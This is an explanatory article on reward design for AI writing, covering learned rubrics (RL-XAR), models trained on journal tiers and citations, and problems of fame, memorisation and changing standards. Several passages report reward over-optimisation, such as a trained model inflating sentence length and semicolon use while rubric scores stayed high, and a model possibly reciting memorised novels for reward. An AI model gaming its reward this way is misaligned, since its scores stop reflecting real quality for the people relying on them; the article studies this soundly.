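Li and colleagues' solution, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), starts with expert texts and a model's attempts to write the same passages. One AI model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for each passage, and another scores both versions out of ten. A third model, the optimiser, receives the score gaps between the human and model versions, along with details of the worst cases. It then rewrites the rubric-writing instructions to widen the gap in the human's favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

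For papers, they did this with 32 sections from eight papers and tested the instructions on 20 sections from five others. Over seven rounds of rewriting the instructions, the average score for the human sections in the test rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The best instructions say that a section should keep to its purpose, and that leaving out details that belong elsewhere shows good judgement.

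The researchers trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on the learned rubrics. They then looked for new rubrics on which the human texts beat the improved model's texts, added these to the reward and trained again. In principle, this continues until the optimiser can no longer find a rubric that favours the human texts. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 as the judge, on a scale where the original human text scores 10.

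| Task | Before training | After training | Best other AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuations of novels | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

Each score for papers in the table is the lowest from three sets of rubrics. The trained model scored 11.3 and 10.4 on the two sets used in its training, and 9.6 on the third, which was not. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 9.6 on the third set, so the trained model's lead in the table comes from rubrics it had trained on. The tie is still respectable, because the optimiser had chosen the third set to expose the trained model's remaining faults.

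The first round of training for papers raised the model's score on the first set of rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered its score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. The model had apparently picked up new faults that the second set penalized. Another round of training brought the second score back to 10.4.

For fiction, the model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. The test novels were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. There was only one round of training, so the model's score of 8.2 comes from the kind of rubric it trained on, and some of the gain may be over-optimisation. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with the original authors' 17, and it used semicolons nearly ten times as often as before. When the researchers added a small program that rewarded sentence lengths and punctuation closer to the original's, the average fell to 20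 words but the rubric score was still 8.2, so the rubrics evidently didn't measure the problem.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gain on Wikipedia articles was small because either the trained model or the AI judge used in training was too weak. Another likely reason is that the model had to write about fairly obscure subjects from little more than a title and a section heading, and a rubric can't supply facts that the model lacks.

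The researchers also judged the trained and untrained models' writing themselves, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. These results are very unlikely to be luck. But the researchers had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove, so they may have recognised the trained model's output. They also didn't compare its writing with the original authors' writing, so these tests show that it improved but not that it came close to expert writing.

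### Could this reward recognise work better than the original?

The learned rubrics can score a model above the human, as the 11.3 shows. They also draw on many authors. If one author is good at dialogue and another at pacing, a model that learns from both could write better than either.

In the next round, the optimiser searches for a rubric that ranks the human's work above the model's again, whether or not it is better. Suppose a rubric scores stories for economy and subtext. The original story gets 8 for economy and 6 for subtext, and the model's story gets 7 and 9. With equal weights, the model's story wins by 8 to 7. The original wins only if economy has more than three-quarters of the weight, so the optimiser will favour a rubric with that weighting. Training on it would encourage the model to give up subtext for economy. Keeping the earlier rubrics in the reward should limit the damage.

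If the model's story is better on both criteria, no weighting of them will rank the human's story higher. The optimiser then has to find a new criterion on which the human's story is better. This might be a real quality that nobody had listed, or only a sign of human authorship, such as an old-fashioned turn of phrase. If the optimiser finds no such criterion, training stops, and the model keeps its advantage but doesn't improve further.

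Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a human wrote the text. On the learned rubrics, human papers outscored GPT-5.6's versions by 1.39 points among the best-written papers, 0.95 among average ones and 0.37 among the weakest. However, the researchers used an AI model's ratings of writing quality both to sort these papers and to choose the "expert" papers from which they learned the rubrics, so the result may partly show that two AI assessments agree. The expert stories and Wikipedia articles had better credentials, namely literary prizes for the stories and quality awards from Wikipedia's editors for the articles.

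A company could avoid assuming that the human's version is better by having readers compare the two versions blind, then removing or reversing the pairs where they prefer the model's. With 52 passages and five readers for each, this would take only 260 comparisons a round, but these would be new ratings.

### Training on journals' choices

Developers who train models on past choices between human works don't have to assume that people write better than models. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict where papers had been published in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. For management research, experts on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and each paper received its journal's tier. An AI model summarised each paper's research question and framing in 120–150 words, leaving out the authors,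 the journal and the results.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 4,479 of these summaries and tested them on 120 from newer papers, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best fine-tuned model, the small Qwen3-4B, was right 59.2% of the time. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time individually and 41.6% by majority vote. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%.

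In these figures, a small model scored far higher than experts at judging research, but the comparison was uneven. Only about three experts judged each summary, and the majority figure leaves out 31 summaries on which they tied. More votes probably wouldn't have helped much, though, because 174 junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per summary and their majority was right only 40.8% of the time.

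More importantly, the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples of where the boundaries between tiers lay, while the experts had to rely on their own idea of them. The experts barely agreed on exact tiers (a kappa of 0.047), but agreed moderately on which summaries were better (0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses). Gong and colleagues also had some models choose the better of two summaries, which doesn't depend on where the boundaries are.

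| Judge | Right tier out of four | Right summary out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | about 25% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 55.0% | 84.3% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on tiers but raised its accuracy on pairs by only about eight points. The model could already rank the summaries fairly well, and much of what it learned was where to draw the boundaries between tiers. Accuracy on pairs is the better guide for reinforcement learning, because the reward mainly has to rank one output above another. The gain on pairs is still useful, but much less striking than 59% against 42%. The experts might also have done much better on pairs than on tiers.

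The models may also have learned which topics appear in which journals. The lowest tier includes specialised and regional journals, so the topic alone may sometimes reveal the tier. Gong and colleagues argue that surface clues can't explain the results, because models without fine-tuning were close to chance. But a model may need fine-tuning to learn which clues go with which tier.

Fine-tuning worked in all eight social sciences tested, with the best model's accuracy ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. The most confident tenth of predictions were correct 94.6% of the time on average across the fields. A developer could use only those predictions and send the rest to experts. Training for all eight fields cost only about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on a single high-end chip.

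### Is getting published the same as being good?

The labels in this study record where a paper appeared, which depends on more than the idea. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect judge of ideas wouldn't predict the tiers perfectly. All the papers had also been published, so the data included no work that every journal rejected.

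In *Merit or networks?*, Li (2026) used a similar model to score the ideas in 6,208 economics working papers. Among papers with ideas that the model rated only "fair", 1.9% of those by authors with no connections to journal editors or other well-placed economists reached one of the five most prestigious journals, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors. Some of this gap may reflect quality that the model couldn't detect, but it suggests that journals partly reward connections. Removing names from the training data helps, but a model can still learn to favour the topics and phrases that well-connected authors use.

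The model's scores were also better at predicting publication than later influence. How well a study was carried out predicted its citations about five times as strongly as the idea score did. In Li's words, the score captures "what the top journals take", rather than what gets cited. A model rewarded for this score might learn to propose research that sounds like a paper in a top journal.

Connections may matter less elsewhere. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), neither the authors' university nor their publication record predicted which papers reached the top three finance journals. An AI referee's overall score did, although the referee had not been trained on journal decisions. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to get in. In contrast, *PRISM* (2026) found that human reviews predicted whether a paper was accepted but AI reviewers'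 scores didn't. The studies used different papers and models, so a developer would need to check each field separately.

### Citations as votes

Citations show what researchers found useful after a paper came out. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The largest Qwen3 model they tried improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% without this training.

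The improvement extended to papers published after the training data ended, where the same model rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. It also got better at predicting which of two papers had received higher scores from conference reviewers. When both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor, the gains were still at least eight points, so the models had learned more than which authors are famous.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge as the reward for a model that proposes follow-up research. Three frontier models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But they also preferred the trained model's ideas 73.0% of the time when the reward came from a judge that had not learned from citations. Most of the apparent improvement therefore didn't depend on citations, and some of it may reflect the frontier models' preferences. Nobody carried out the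 proposed research or asked scientists whether it was worth doing.

A judge trained on citations learns what a whole field tends to value, which may not suit every researcher. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) proposes learning a shared standard first, then adapting it to one researcher using a few of that person's choices. This seems sensible for fiction too, where existing choices could teach a model what most readers like, and editors could spend their limited time showing it where their own taste differs.

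### Fame, memory and new forms

Past choices partly reflect fame and fashion. Readers buy a novel because it won a prize, and researchers cite a paper because others have. Comparing works by the same author removes some of the effect of fame, but a model can still learn that a topic was fashionable.

Famous texts cause another problem because models may have memorised them. A model asked to continue a well-known novel could recite the next page and earn a high score without learning to write. Li and colleagues at Meta therefore favoured authors' less popular books and dropped any passage from which a model could reproduce 20 words in a row, or more than 5% of the 13-word sequences. This should prevent most copying. But an AI judge might still recognise an author whose words it can't recite, and give the passage a higher score because of the author's reputation.

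Standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015–2020, its accuracy on recent papers was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The model trained on older papers rated about 50% too many papers as exceptional, apparently because top journals have become harder to get into. In fiction, preferred styles may change as well as the bar for quality. The novels in Meta's experiment were old enough to be out of copyright, and a model that learns from them may pick up habits a modern editor would cut.

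Retraining on recent choices would help with this, but those choices may be more influenced by AI. Conferences already give reviewers AI-written assessments, and some editors presumably ask chatbots to assess submissions. Models trained on those decisions will partly be learning from earlier models.

Past choices are hardest to rely on for work in a form that hardly existed when people made them. Suppose someone writes a good novel as the edit history of a Wikipedia article. A reward model trained on prize-winning novels would have no similar winners in its training data, and may give the novel a low score for lacking scenes and chapters. Human judges can be conservative too, and Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit reviewers' known bias against novel research. But an editor can read the strange novel and change their mind about what a novel can be. Past choices can't show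 how today's editors would react to it, so new ratings are most valuable for unfamiliar work.

### Waiting to see what lasts

Later outcomes can correct some of these choices. If other scientists repeat an experiment and get a different result, that counts against the paper even if a good journal published it. But replication tests whether a finding is true, and a trivial finding can also replicate. For fiction, early sales depend heavily on marketing and the author's name. Sales ten years later are probably a better guide to quality, and rereading may be better still, because people rarely reread a novel that bored them.

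AI models can sometimes predict such outcomes, but not reliably. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) used them to look for biotechnology papers that would later influence technology. Their picks were about nine times better than random selection among papers from the journal *Cell*, but worse than random among papers from *The FASEB Journal*.

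Developers can use old outcomes to decide which quick judgements to trust, since waiting ten years for each reward would be too slow for training. Suppose library records show that 30% of the stories one editor chose a decade ago still have regular readers, compared with 20% for another editor. With about 100 stories from each, a company would have a 95% chance of ranking the two editors correctly, if their magazines were similar. It could then give more weight to the first editor's opinion of new stories, including stories written by AI. The company would learn little from the records about good stories that both editors turned down, because many of those never found readers.
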